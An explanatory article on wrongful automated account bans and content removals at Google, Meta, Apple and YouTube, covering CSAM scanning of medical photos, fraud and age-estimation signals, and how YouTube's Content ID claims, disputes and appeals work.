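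Google's reasons for refusing service to these men may have had little to do with the photos. Hessick speculated that refusing was easier for Google than deciding what parents may photograph. Techdirt's *Horrifying* argues that the press and politicians punish companies far more for missing an abuser than for banning an innocent parent. That seems plausible, because a company that restores a thousand wrongly closed accounts and one abuser's account can expect headlines about the abuser.

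Other evidence suggests that missing context affects many people besides parents with sick children. Facebook's data scientists examined a sample of users whom the company had flagged for sharing inappropriate images of children. More than 75% showed no malicious intent, according to NZ Herald. Some were teenagers in relationships who had shared pictures of themselves, and others had passed on a crude joke. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, puts the sample at 150 accounts, too few for a precise estimate. These people may well have shared images that a platform should remove, but that does not by itself justify closing their accounts and alerting the police.

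Users can also lose their accounts over illegal images they didn't know they had. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Mark Russo, an app developer, put a widely used AI training dataset on his Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. Google suspended his accounts. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he could not get into his accounts for months.

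### What Google changed afterwards

In October 2022, two months after the Times published the fathers' stories, Jasper promised Google would give more detailed reasons for suspensions. She also said users who appealed would be able to submit documents from independent professionals or the police. Mark had already sent Google a police report, so the reform could help people like him only if reviewers gave such documents more weight.

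The Times published a follow-up that December about a mother in Colorado. Google had told her in August that her YouTube account contained harmful content that might be illegal, and refused to reconsider. It took her weeks to find out that her nine-year-old son had used an old phone of hers to upload a video of himself dancing naked. Google restored the account after four months, once the newspaper had raised the case, but did not tell her, according to Michael Tsai's blog, in *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023).

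The two fathers did not benefit. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* quotes a later update from the Times reporter, Kashmir Hill, that neither had recovered his account. One had retrieved some of the data that Google had given to the police. This was presumably Mark, since he had asked the San Francisco police for a copy of his data, which they had kept on a thumb drive.

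A case from 2023 tested the revised appeals process. Jennifer Watkins, a medical worker in Australia, let her seven-year-old twins use a tablet that was logged into her Google account. One of them uploaded a video of his bottom to YouTube on a classmate's dare. YouTube's software flagged it within minutes, an employee confirmed the violation, and Watkins lost her email, photos and documents. This time Google told her the reason was child exploitation. She explained what her sons had done, but Google rejected her repeated appeals over more than a month. Support agents told her even a child's oblivious act broke the rules. A day after a Times reporter asked about the case, Google restored the account and acknowledged that nobody had uploaded the video maliciously.

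Better notice had allowed Watkins to give the right explanation, but her explanation made no difference until a journalist repeated it. She suggested the obvious remedy, a warning before Google cut off everything.

Google says that people review all newly identified CSAM before the company acts, and that they may examine surrounding content and other signals from the account. Under its current rules, Google may show the user an educational warning, restrict some services or disable the account, depending on how serious the violation is. The milder options are probably the most useful change, because they let Google remove a child's silly video without treating the parent as an abuser. Google hasn't published how often it chooses the warning.

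Reviewers also have better medical guidance. Google's *A vital new resource in the fight against child sexual abuse material* announces guidelines that the company developed with the UK's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, partly to help reviewers distinguish medical images from others. The guidelines may prevent some mistakes, but reviewers still can't tell why somebody took a picture if it contains no clue.

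Google considers at most two appeals in child exploitation cases, and Google's *Your account is disabled* warns that people who lose accounts for such violations may be unable to download their data. The account may contain material that Google cannot lawfully return, but that hardly explains why someone should lose ten years of unrelated email.

Successful appeals are still rare. According to the European Commission, Google reinstated 10 accounts after 297 complaints in the EU in 2023, and 19 after 216 complaints in 2024. The success rate rose from about 3% to 9%, but the numbers are small and Google gave no reasons for the reinstatements. The figures also don't show how many bans were wrong, because a case like Mark's would count as a failed appeal. Meta has also made such an accusation by mistake and apologised to the Maryland family involved, according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram,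 Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*.

### A breast-cancer post and footage of the Syrian war

The context a classifier lacks is sometimes easier to supply. In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted eight photos showing symptoms of breast cancer, five of them with visible nipples. Software at Facebook, as Meta was then called, removed the post even though the company's ban on most female nudity had an exception for breast-cancer awareness.

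A Portuguese headline in the picture said that the post was about breast cancer, whereas the nurse's request to Mark was not visible in his photos. The Oversight Board selected the case as one of its first, and Facebook then admitted the mistake and restored the post. The Board still ruled on the case in January 2021. It found that the software had failed to recognise the words in the headline, and asked the company to improve its detection of text in images and to let users appeal to a person when software had removed their posts under the nudity rules.

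Meta has since improved that detection. The Board reported that in one month of early 2023, the change sent human reviewers a few thousand posts that software would previously have removed. Flagging a post that might be educational is a much easier task for software than determining whether it is.

War footage is harder to classify, because the same video can be both propaganda and evidence. An armed group may publish a film of a killing to frighten its enemies or attract recruits, and an investigator may upload an identical copy to help identify the killers. In the summer of 2017, YouTube introduced new machine-learning software to find extremist videos. By August, human rights groups were complaining that YouTube had removed thousands of videos documenting atrocities in Syria, along with entire channels. YouTube acknowledged that it sometimes made mistakes, and it restored some of the material.

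For the people who had filmed or collected these videos, a removal could mean losing the only public copy of evidence for a future trial. Some of these people had died or fled by then and could not appeal. A video's upload date and the other footage on its channel can help investigators establish where and when it was filmed, so a saved copy of the file alone may be less useful.

YouTube now has an explicit exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material, and it asks uploaders to explain graphic footage, in some cases within the video itself. This is practical for a documentary maker with time to edit, but much less so for someone filming an air raid on a phone. EU rules on terrorist content, which have applied since June 2022, also exempt material shared for journalism or research. A platform still has to recognise the purpose before it can apply either exception.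 The Syrian Archive, a group that preserves footage of the war, keeps its own copies so that the evidence isn't lost if a platform removes it by mistake.

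## Account bans triggered by behaviour, fraud and identity signals

A platform can also ban somebody without objecting to anything they have posted. Systems that look for fraud, stolen accounts, spam networks and underage users examine where an account's owner logs in, how they pay, which other accounts they seem to run and how old they appear to be. These systems have to act quickly, because a thief who gets into an email account can use it to reset the owner's other passwords within minutes. These systems probably also catch most of the fake accounts that Meta removes each quarter, since a new fake account may have posted little for a content classifier to score.

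These bans are harder for an innocent user to contest than a content removal, where there is a photo or post to argue about. The evidence may be a login pattern the user never noticed, and the company has a reason to keep it secret, because disclosing it would show fraudsters which signals to avoid.

### How weak signals add up

A correct password does not prove who is logging in, since thieves often have it. IlSoftware.it's *Google blocca gli account per errore* (2026) lists other information Google can use: the device, the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the approximate location, past logins and changes in the user's habits. An unusual combination can lead Google to ask for more proof of identity or to restrict the account. Google does not publish how it weights these signals or what thresholds it uses.

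The simplest way to combine signals is a rule, such as locking any account whose user logs in from a new country and changes the recovery email within an hour. A company can also assign points to each signal and act when the total passes a threshold. Scoring works better against fraudsters who vary their methods, because it does not depend on any one signal. But a decision based on a score is harder to explain to the user who is locked out, who may have done several slightly unusual things without doing anything wrong.

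Some invented figures show how weak signals can make a strong case, and how that case can be mistaken. Suppose that 100 accounts in every million are fraudulent, and that three signals occur at these rates:

| Signal | Fraudulent accounts | Honest accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Active again after a long dormancy | 20% | 1% |
| Redeems a gift or free trial | 30% | 1% |
| Uses a new device | 80% | 10% |

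No single signal identifies fraud well. If the company locked every account that redeemed an offer, it would catch 30 fraudulent accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. Combining the signals seems to work far better. If they occur independently, multiplying the percentages gives about 5 fraudulent and 10 honest accounts with all three signals, so such an account has roughly a one in three chance of being fraudulent.

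But the signals are correlated among honest people. Someone who receives a free trial may revive an old account to use it, and has probably bought a new phone since the account was last active. Suppose a fifth of honest people who revive an account redeem an offer, and 60% of those use a new device. Then about 1,200 honest accounts will show all three signals, and fewer than one in 200 of the accounts the company locks will be fraudulent.

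A model trained on past cases can learn that these signals go together in honest users, provided that somebody has labelled those users correctly. This is difficult because a company may never find out that it locked out an honest person who gave up. If it records that person as a fraudster, the next model will learn from the wrong label. According to Google's *We've significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions*, legitimate advertisers also sometimes lose their accounts, either because Google makes a mistake or because they break a policy unintentionally.

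### A dormant Google account and a gift subscription

Something similar happened to Noah Dunnagan, a support engineer at the cloud platform Railway. On Saturday 28 November 2026 he logged in to an idle Google account, a secondary one he had created a few years earlier, to activate a gift of Google One, the company's paid subscription. He then logged in to Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, and had to verify his identity. Google disabled the account before he had finished. He gave this order of events to Business Insider by email, as relayed in IT之家's *工程师被谷歌误封号，皮查伊承诺改进自动化账户封禁机制*.

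Google alleged in its notice that Dunnagan had probably created and used the account with others, in breach of its policies, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Google Account Suspensions a 'Four-Alarm Fire'* (2026). TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake* quotes a further suspicion, that the account "might have been created by a computer program or a bot". Dunnagan could appeal and download his data, and Google set permanent deletion for 24 October 2027.

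He posted a screenshot on X that had more than 4.6 million views by 30 November, according to Infobae's *Google resuelve el bloqueo erróneo de cuentas de Gmail* (2026). Employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, took up his case, and he got the account back on 29 November, less than 17 hours after he complained.

The post spread widely because many developers took it as proof that paying for Google's AI tools could lead to losing their email. The worry had some basis. Sharma (2026) explains in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Google's terms already let it suspend access to Antigravity when someone routes an Antigravity login through third-party coding tools. Google told users that those cases were separate from Dunnagan's. It promised to restore access automatically to users suspended for this reason once they reconfirmed that they would follow the rules, though repeat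 offenders could be permanently excluded.

Google said Dunnagan's suspension was a mistake caused by a false positive in its automated systems, which look for signs of hijacking or abuse "the same way a bank monitors for fraudulent account access". In the full statement, reprinted by NDTV Profit, Google denied any connection with the use of Gemini (its AI models) or Antigravity, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, repeated the denial. Google added that it normally penalises misuse of these tools by disabling only the tool, after a warning. NDTV Profit notes that Google's policy on generative AI still allows the company, in some circumstances, to restrict the whole account of someone who repeatedly breaks the rules.

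Dunnagan largely accepted this. He blamed the long inactivity followed by the gift, and Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind also pointed to the revival of an idle account. But Dunnagan told Business Insider that some step in the sequence had triggered the ban, and the last step was the identity check for Antigravity. Google's denial is credible on the point that mattered most to developers, that it was not punishing him for how he used AI. Only Google can say whether his first login to a new service slightly raised a fraud score.

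Google's explanation also doesn't quite match its notice. In the notice, Google accused Dunnagan of running a bot account, but the explanation was mostly about hijacking. The two suspicions call for different responses, because a company can reasonably plan to delete a bot account, which has no rightful owner, while the owner of a hijacked account urgently needs it back. If a single score covers "hijacking or abuse", the company may lock an account without deciding which it suspects, and the user won't know what to prove.

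### What text messages can fix

Google promised to let more locked-out users verify themselves with a code sent by text message. Pichai said this would let people fix the problem "in seconds, without waiting on us", according to ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026). Reports give the start date as either 30 November or 1 December, apparently because Google wrote "tomorrow" when it was 29 November in the United States but already 30 November in India. Users can still appeal if the text message doesn't help.

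This should help people like Dunnagan. A code sent to a phone number that has been on the account for years is fairly good evidence that the owner is back. It is weaker evidence that the user isn't a bot, because fraudsters can obtain phone numbers in bulk. IlSoftware.it warns that thieves can also intercept text messages, trick people into revealing the codes or take over a victim's number. It asks why Google doesn't make more use of passkeys, which are cryptographic credentials stored on a user's device. That is a good question for active users, but an account that has been idle for years may not have a passkey. People who get their mobile service from Google, like Mark in San Francisco, could lose their number along with their account.

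Google also said that false positives are rare, but gave no figures. It added that it never deletes emails, photos or files because of a temporary lock. On 1 December, TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) reported that some X users disputed this, saying that files and emails were missing when they got back into their accounts. Nobody appears to have verified those complaints, and the users may have lost data for other reasons.

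Dunnagan's employer, Railway, had already suffered a much more expensive mistake. On 19 May 2026 Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's production account "as part of an automated action", according to the company's incident report, quoted in *Google suspended Railway's account, taking down their entire platform for hours* (Birchler, 2026). *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (Hale, 2026) describes the anger at Railway afterwards. Railway's experience suggests that Google did not always have a person check automated decisions before suspending large business customers, even though a mistaken suspension can take other businesses offline too.

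### A tampered gift card at Apple

Payments give companies some of their most useful fraud signals, because thieves usually have to turn what they steal into money or goods. These signals can also be misleading. The developer Ed Andersen says that Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his Android phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended him from YouTube's revenue-sharing programme. His story spread as new alongside Dunnagan's, but he later clarified that it was a year old and that he had kept his Gmail and photos. He spent weeks dealing with support before he regained his payments and advertising accounts.

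Paris Buttfield-Addison is an Australian who has written more than 20 technical books, many about programming for Apple devices. In December 2025 he tried to redeem an A$500 gift card to pay for his iCloud storage. He had bought it from a major retailer and had the receipt. The code failed, and the retailer suggested that the card had been compromised and agreed to replace it. Soon afterwards Apple locked his account, which he had held for about 25 years.

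According to his blog, hey.paris (2025), he lost access to terabytes of family photos and the software he had bought, and his devices signed him out of Apple's messaging service. Apple staff insisted that they had blocked only the "Media and Services" side of the account. He also could not use the company's secure system to send documents to support, because it required a working Apple account.

The most likely explanation is a common type of theft. According to TidBITS's *Gift Card Scam Funnels Millions in Apple Devices Through New Hampshire Warehouses*, thieves take gift cards from shops, copy the numbers and PINs, and put the cards back on the racks. When a customer buys one and loads money onto it, the thieves spend the money immediately, before the customer enters the code.

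Apple then has a record of two people trying to use the same card. The thief's purchase went through normally, while the honest buyer tried to redeem a card that had already been used, as someone with a stolen or guessed number might. A system that treats the failed attempt as a sign of fraud will lock out the victim. The receipt would show who bought the card, but the software making the first decision presumably did not have it.

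TidBITS's *Compromised Apple Gift Card Saga Ends Well, but Risks Remain* (2025) confirms that Apple restored the account on 18 December, five days after Buttfield-Addison first wrote about it. An employee from Apple's executive relations team told him by phone that somebody had already redeemed the card in some way and that this had led to the block on his account. The evidence that the gift card was the trigger is therefore good, although the public knows Apple's explanation only through him. heise online's *Apple account blocked* refers to repeated failed attempts to enter the code, whereas he described a single attempt. Several failures would look more suspicious, but an honest person who thought they had mistyped a long code would probably also try again.

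Ordinary support staff had refused to tell him why Apple had closed the account and said that escalating the case would make no difference. According to 9to5Mac, the case reached executive relations only after media attention. The employee who solved the problem advised him to buy gift cards only from Apple. That advice is sensible for customers but strange coming from Apple, which authorises other shops to sell the cards.

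### Links to other accounts

A senior adviser at Apple had earlier told Buttfield-Addison to create a new account. He was afraid to, because Apple might link it to the locked one and treat it as an attempt to get around the ban. His fear was reasonable, since platforms look for links between accounts because a ban does little to stop a spammer who can quickly open another one. Two accounts may share a device, an internet address, a payment card or a recovery phone number, and each shared detail makes it more likely that one person controls both.

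All of these links have innocent explanations. Families share tablets, a student may share a computer with hundreds of strangers, and mobile networks often put many customers behind a single IP address. Dunnagan did have more than one Google account, as do many people who keep work and private email separate.

YouTube forbids people whose channels it has terminated from running other channels, and terminates any it finds. In November 2025, several creators complained that YouTube had closed their channels over supposed links to channels they did not know. The best known was Enderman, who makes videos about computers and had hundreds of thousands of subscribers. He said YouTube had linked him to a Japanese channel he had nothing to do with, which it had terminated for copyright violations. YouTube later restored his channel. It rejected the theory, popular among creators, that a fault in its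 automated systems had caused the terminations.

Even if people did make these decisions, a reviewer can only be as accurate as the evidence linking the two channels. If a system has wrongly linked a creator's channel to one that broke the rules, the reviewer may correctly confirm the violation and then close the creator's channel for it, whatever the creator's own videos contain. The creator also has to prove that they have no connection with a stranger, which is hard without knowing what the supposed connection is.

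A link to a banned account seems to justify a closer look much more than immediate termination. A single shared address is weak evidence, while a shared payment card, recovery number and device together are strong evidence. A company could tell the user which kind of evidence it has without revealing much to professional spammers.

### When an intruder breaks the rules

When an account is hijacked, two people are using it, and the owner can lose it for what the intruder does. This may have happened to Athenia Rodney of JuneteenthNY. Lauren Anderson, a professor in Denver, tells a similar story and gives more detail about the logins.

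Anderson had written online for years about her recovery from a serious accident, and at one point earned more than $5,000 a month from social media. One morning in 2026 she woke to an email from Meta about a login to her Facebook account from New York, made while she was asleep in Denver. Within hours Meta permanently disabled the account, telling her only that she had violated its community standards. She told Denver7 that she appealed and was immediately rejected.

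Her husband then searched the data they had downloaded from the account and found logins from unfamiliar addresses, which Anderson says were in New York, Texas and London. The couple also found evidence that somebody had uploaded illegal images during what looked like an identity check. If so, the intruder may never have published the images. The motive is a guess, but the intruder may have wanted to get the account banned or may have just uploaded whatever files they had. Meta did not respond to Denver7's questions, so the story relies on what Anderson said and the records she found.

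The email matters most because it shows that Meta had noticed the unusual New York login before it banned her, so it had some evidence that someone other than the account's owner was breaking its rules. When illegal material appears soon after a suspicious login, the platform could remove the material, make any report the law requires and lock the account until the owner proves their identity. Making the ban permanent does nothing more to stop the intruder, who can steal other accounts.

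When a user claims that a hacker put illegal images in their account, Meta can test the claim better than the user can. It can check whether the suspicious session came from a device the owner had used before, whether somebody changed the password first, and whether anything similar appeared in earlier years. None of these checks is conclusive, and an abuser can lie about being hacked and use a virtual private network to fake a login from London. But together the checks provide the same kind of evidence that companies already consider strong enough to lock people out.

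A company can also recognise a hijacking and still leave the victim without service. In a post on Google's developer forum, *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days*, a business describes how intruders used its cloud project to run Google's AI models. Google flagged the activity as "consistent with hijacking" and suspended the project, which contained a system the business depended on. The owners say they deleted the access key they suspected the intruders had stolen, but were still waiting for Google to restore the project. The post is unverified. If it is accurate, Google was right to suspend the project, since that stopped the intruders, but it should have had a quick way to restore it.

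### Estimating a user's age

Some systems remove people for being too young. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they had identified as belonging to under-16s.

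That is more than two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 15. The number is plausible, since many children use several platforms and some accounts were probably spares. But like Meta's count of fake accounts, it includes any mistakes, and there is much less evidence of adults losing accounts than of the total.

Platforms can start with the birth date a user has entered, but children lie about it and so do some adults. They can also estimate age from behaviour, such as whom a user follows and what birthday messages they receive, or ask for a face scan. All these estimates have errors, and users slightly above the age limit are the most likely to be wrongly judged too young. Suppose the limit is 16, a system's estimates are right on average, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. The system would judge about 16% of people who had just turned 18 to be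 under 16, along with about 2% of those who had just turned 20 and a few in a million of those who had just turned 25.

The same system would also let through about 31% of children who had just turned 15. A company could cut the mistakes among 18-year-olds to about 2% by acting only on estimates below 14. But it would then miss 69% of the 15-year-olds, and the regulator might reasonably question whether it was making a serious effort.

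On these assumptions, a face scan would almost never mistake a middle-aged adult for a child. Estimates based on behaviour could go wrong in less predictable ways, because a teacher, a children's entertainer or a parent who lends out a phone may have an account that looks like a child's. An adult wrongly judged to be a child can easily understand the accusation and usually disprove it, for example with an identity document. Australian platforms have to offer an alternative for people who don't want to hand one over. Somebody accused of being a bot, or of secretly owning a stranger's channel, has no equivalent document.

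## Automated copyright claims on YouTube

YouTube can't reliably tell from a song or film clip who owns it or who has permission to use it, so it leaves most copyright decisions to the companies that claim to own the work. These companies supply the recordings that Content ID, YouTube's automated copyright system, looks for in videos. They also choose in advance what happens to matching videos and rule on the uploader's first objections.

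Content ID processed 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, or nearly 7 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which draws on YouTube's transparency report. The total was about 14% higher than in 2024. Most claims leave the video online and redirect its advertising revenue, so an uploader who receives a wrongful claim is more likely to lose money than to lose the video.

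### From reference file to claim

A record label, film studio or other rightsholder gives YouTube a reference file, which is a recording of the work, along with the work's title and who owns it in which countries. YouTube's software computes a digital fingerprint from the file. The fingerprint serves much the same purpose as a perceptual hash, but for sound and video. When part of an uploaded video matches the fingerprint, the software automatically places a claim on the video. If the match is uncertain, the software can queue it for someone to review first.

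The rightsholder has already chosen what the claim will do. It can block the video, leave it up and track its viewing figures, or leave it up and take the advertising revenue, sometimes sharing some with the uploader. The choice can vary by country, so the same video may earn money for a label in France and be unavailable in Japan. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, any active claim blocks a Short (YouTube's vertical video format) that lasts between one and three minutes, even when the rightsholder only wanted to track it.

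*Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software first checks music for the same recording and, if it finds none, compares the melody. A singer can therefore receive a claim for a cover version that she recorded herself. One upload can also receive several claims, for instance from the label that owns the recording and the publisher that owns the composition.

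Some uploaders change the pitch of a song or mirror the picture to avoid detection. YouTube adjusts its matching to catch these copies, but it acknowledges that going too far would also flag works that are merely similar, the same trade-off as with a looser PDQ threshold. When the software misses a video, some rightsholders can claim it by hand if they mark exactly where their material appears. They made about 6.9 million manual claims in 2024, or 0.31% of copyright actions that year, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

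### Who may use Content ID

Applicants for Content ID must own exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that people frequently upload to YouTube, according to YouTube's *How Content ID works*. In 2025, 7,626 rightsholders had access to Content ID and 4,454 used it. TorrentFreak reports that those 4,454 made 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. They averaged about 560,000 claims each. By comparison, 295,531 rightsholders sent removal requests through YouTube's public web form.

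YouTube restricts access to Content ID because mistakes and lies do more damage in an automated system. A false request through the web form affects one video or a handful, but YouTube warns that one bad reference file can affect thousands. The company judged more than 6% of the web form's removal requests in 2025 to be likely false ownership claims, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools. If Content ID were open to everyone, the people who make these claims would probably use it too, and could affect many more videos.

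Small labels and independent musicians can still take part through distributors and rights-management companies, which make claims on their behalf for a fee or a share of the revenue. This makes the system fairer to them, but YouTube then depends partly on these companies to check that their clients own what they register.

### One dispute from start to finish

Suppose a pianist posts her own recording of a Bach prelude and runs ads on it. YouTube's software matches it to a record label's reference file of another performance, and the label's settings direct the ad revenue to the label. The claim is wrong because Bach's music is out of copyright and the pianist owns her recording.

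How much money she can recover depends on how quickly she acts. Under YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, if she disputes the claim within five days, YouTube holds all the revenue from the first day of the claim and eventually pays it to whoever wins. If she waits until 20 March, YouTube holds only what the video earns from then on, because it has already released the earlier revenue to the label. Waiting can be expensive for a video that gets most of its views in its first week or two.

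She disputes the claim on 3 March. Under the rules in YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the label has 30 days to respond. It can release the claim, reject the dispute and reinstate the claim, or send YouTube a formal removal request. If it does nothing, the claim expires.

The label rejects the dispute on 2 April, the last possible day, and she appeals on 4 April. She may first have to complete a one-time verification, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*. The same five-day rule applies to the revenue. The label now has seven days to respond. YouTube once allowed 30, as Tubefilter's *YouTube cuts Content ID appeal period from 30 days to seven* reports. This time the label must either give up the claim or submit a removal request, which is a takedown notice with legal consequences.

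If the request is valid, YouTube removes the video and gives her channel a copyright strike. She can respond with a counter-notification, a legal request to restore the video. She has to explain her right to use everything in the video, and YouTube must share the notification with the label. Anyone worried about disclosing personal information can have a lawyer or other representative file for them, according to YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification*.

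YouTube forwards the counter-notification if it meets the legal requirements and clearly explains the uploader's right to the material. According to YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification*, the label then has 10 US business days to show that it has taken legal action. Otherwise, YouTube may restore the video.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Software, using the claimant's settings | None | Goes to the claimant unless the uploader disputes within 5 days |
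| Dispute | Claimant | 30 days | YouTube holds it |
| Appeal | Claimant | 7 days | YouTube holds it |
| Removal request | YouTube checks that it is valid | None stated | The video earns nothing while offline |
| Counter-notification | YouTube checks it, then the claimant must sue or give way | 10 US business days | The video earns nothing while offline |
| Lawsuit | A court | Set by the court | Depends on the outcome |

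If the label uses all the time available, the pianist waits about eight weeks. A judge would be the first person outside the label to rule on who owns the music.

An uploader whose video is blocked can skip the initial dispute and appeal immediately, which cuts the first wait from 30 days to seven. This helps when a video is topical and will lose most of its value within a month. But it also brings the uploader closer to a strike, because the claimant must then file a removal request to keep the video down.

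YouTube lets the claimant review both the dispute and the appeal. Its stated reason is that it does not know who has licensed what and cannot determine which uses count as exceptions to copyright. This is a good reason when the dispute depends on a private contract, but it is less convincing for a Bach prelude, because anyone can confirm from the date of Bach's death that the composition is out of copyright.

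### How disputes end

Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the 2.5 billion claims made in 2025, or 0.51%. TorrentFreak reports that 67.42% of the disputes, about 8.7 million, ended in the uploader's favour. Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the rightsholder had to sue or drop the claim, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, or at most about 100.

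In 2024, uploaders disputed 0.54% of automated claims and 1.13% of manual ones. According to TorrentFreak, this suggests that human intervention triggers more complaints. Rightsholders make manual claims on videos that the software has missed, often because the clip is very short or heavily altered. Uploaders of such videos are also more likely to have a legal defence, so the higher dispute rate doesn't show that people are worse than software at recognising copyrighted material.

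Over 65% of disputes in 2024 also ended in the uploader's favour. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) counts a dispute as resolved for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or if the claim expires after 30 days without an answer, so the figure does not by itself show that most disputed claims were wrong. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* calls it "dubious" to describe a 30-day wait as a result in the uploader's favour.

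Uploaders may win many of their disputes because the rightsholder doesn't respond and the claim expires. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a study by Berkowitz (2023) of 29 claims, in which rightsholders approved 8 disputes and let the other 21 expire. The sample is far too small to give a rate for all of YouTube.

A claimant who does not answer a dispute may have realised that the claim was wrong, or may have decided that a video earning a few cents was not worth the time. The number of disputes is a less convincing explanation. Active rightsholders averaged about eight disputes a day in 2025, which a company with staff assigned to Content ID could read, although the largest rightsholders must receive many more.

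The ambiguity also affects how critics can use the figures. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, took YouTube's first such figures, for the first half of 2021, as evidence that "overblocking is real". Of the 3.7 million disputes in those six months, 60%, or about 2.2 million, were resolved in the uploader's favor. Many of those claims were surely wrong, but some may have been valid ones that the owner neglected to defend. Most claims also take a video's revenue without blocking the video.

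### Correct matches and wrongful claims

A match between a video and a reference file does not establish that the claimant owns the material they share. YouTube describes a news channel that included NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover in material it supplied to Content ID. The software then made claims against other news channels and creators who had used the footage, and against NASA's channel.

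The fault was in the database, as with the Colombian police cartoon. The same problem can occur with music when a producer sells a drum beat to several artists without exclusive rights. If one artist submits a finished song as a reference file, the software may match the beat in the other artists' songs.

Claimants are supposed to prevent this by submitting only material to which they have exclusive rights. YouTube's *Qualify for Content ID* lists common exceptions, including compilations, video game footage and music licensed non-exclusively. When YouTube finds a bad reference, it can disable the whole file or just the faulty segment and release all the resulting claims, according to YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID*. This is a much better remedy than thousands of separate disputes, but it only works once someone notices the problem.

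The best evidence on public-domain music comes from an audit by Arnórsson and colleagues, who uploaded 15,740 test videos with blank screens and kept them private. Their paper is a preliminary draft, so the figures may change. The test included 790 recordings of classical pieces whose composers' rights had expired. The performers had released the recordings under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse, and YouTube's rules exclude such recordings from Content ID. Content ID should therefore have claimed none of them, but it claimed 359, or 45%.

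About 93% of the claims identified the right composition, but all of them attributed it to the wrong recording. For example, the software might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as someone else's recording from 2010, because two pianists playing the same notes sound much alike.

The 45% false positive rate is for an unusually difficult kind of music, so it doesn't represent the share of all Content ID claims that are wrong. Most claims probably concern recent commercial music, which the software handles much better. When the researchers uploaded 4,000 copyrighted recordings from all genres, the software claimed only 55% of them, but 98% of those claims identified the right work.

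Faulty ownership data made the problem worse. The claimant LatinAutorPerf appeared in 81 of the 417 claims on the classical recordings. Some of these claims listed the wrong composer, including one that attributed a piece by Haydn, who died in 1809, to Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. The researchers consider the pattern consistent with copyfraud, which means falsely claiming copyright over works one doesn't control. Careless data entry could explain an individual wrong label, but hardly such a large share of the claims.

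Copyright can also expire at different times in different countries. Shostakovich's First Symphony is in the public domain in the United States but remains protected in the European Union until 2045. Content ID can limit a claim to certain countries, but the rightsholder has to enter the right ones. In a sample of early 20th-century works, 49% of the claims on pieces that were out of copyright in the United States applied there anyway, compared with 62% for pieces still in copyright there. Whether a claim applied in the United States therefore depended only weakly on the piece's copyright status there.

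YouTube does not require rightsholders to enter an expiry date. Requiring one would be an obvious improvement for old music. The correct date can be difficult to work out, but it is easy when the composer died two centuries ago.

Lawful quotation is a harder problem because a claim can be wrong even when the ownership data is correct. Suppose a film critic shows 20 seconds of a scene to explain why the editing fails. US law may permit this as fair use, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism. Someone else may put the same 20 seconds in a compilation of favourite scenes with no commentary. The two clips can have identical fingerprints even though the law may treat them differently.

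The critic can cut the clip and lose the illustration, or keep it and lose revenue from a video that is mostly her own work. The digital rights group EFF argues in a white paper that filters like Content ID prevent people from expressing themselves in ways copyright law allows. The audit did not test fair use, so these cases would add to the errors it found.

### The Medina and Batista fraud

Jose Medina Teran and Webster Batista exploited Content ID by claiming songs that belonged to other people. Starting in 2017, they falsely told a rights-management company with access to the system that they controlled more than 50,000 songs, many of them Latin. The company made claims on their behalf, and the two men collected more than $23 million in royalties over about four years. US prosecutors charged them in 2021, and both pleaded guilty. In 2023 a federal court sentenced Medina to 70 months in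 prison. Batista received a shorter prison term.

The false claimants got around the restrictions on Content ID by going through an intermediary that already had access. The dispute process was also unlikely to expose them quickly, because a fan who had posted one of the songs knew that it belonged to somebody else and had no reason to question who was taking the revenue. A competing reference file from the real owner could have revealed a conflict, but many musicians have no files in the system.

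The audit suggests this gap is still large. The software made claims on about 90% of major-label recordings but only around half of the others. Some independent musicians may have chosen not to take part, but their absence lets a false owner register first.

### Why most claims go unchallenged

YouTube argues that Content ID gives rightsholders an alternative to removing videos. Rightsholders chose to take the revenue in over 90% of claims in 2025, and by December 2024 YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion in advertising revenue through the system. A label that finds its song in a fan's video can collect revenue from the video, whereas without Content ID it might well demand the video's removal. This seems to benefit both the label and the fan, provided that the label owns the song.

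The company also points to the low dispute rate as a sign that claims are usually right. In 2025, however, uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through its public web form, about 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. Part of the difference probably comes from the abuse that YouTube finds among web form requests. But uploaders also have much more reason to contest a removal, which takes down their video and puts a strike on their channel, than a claim that costs them a few dollars.

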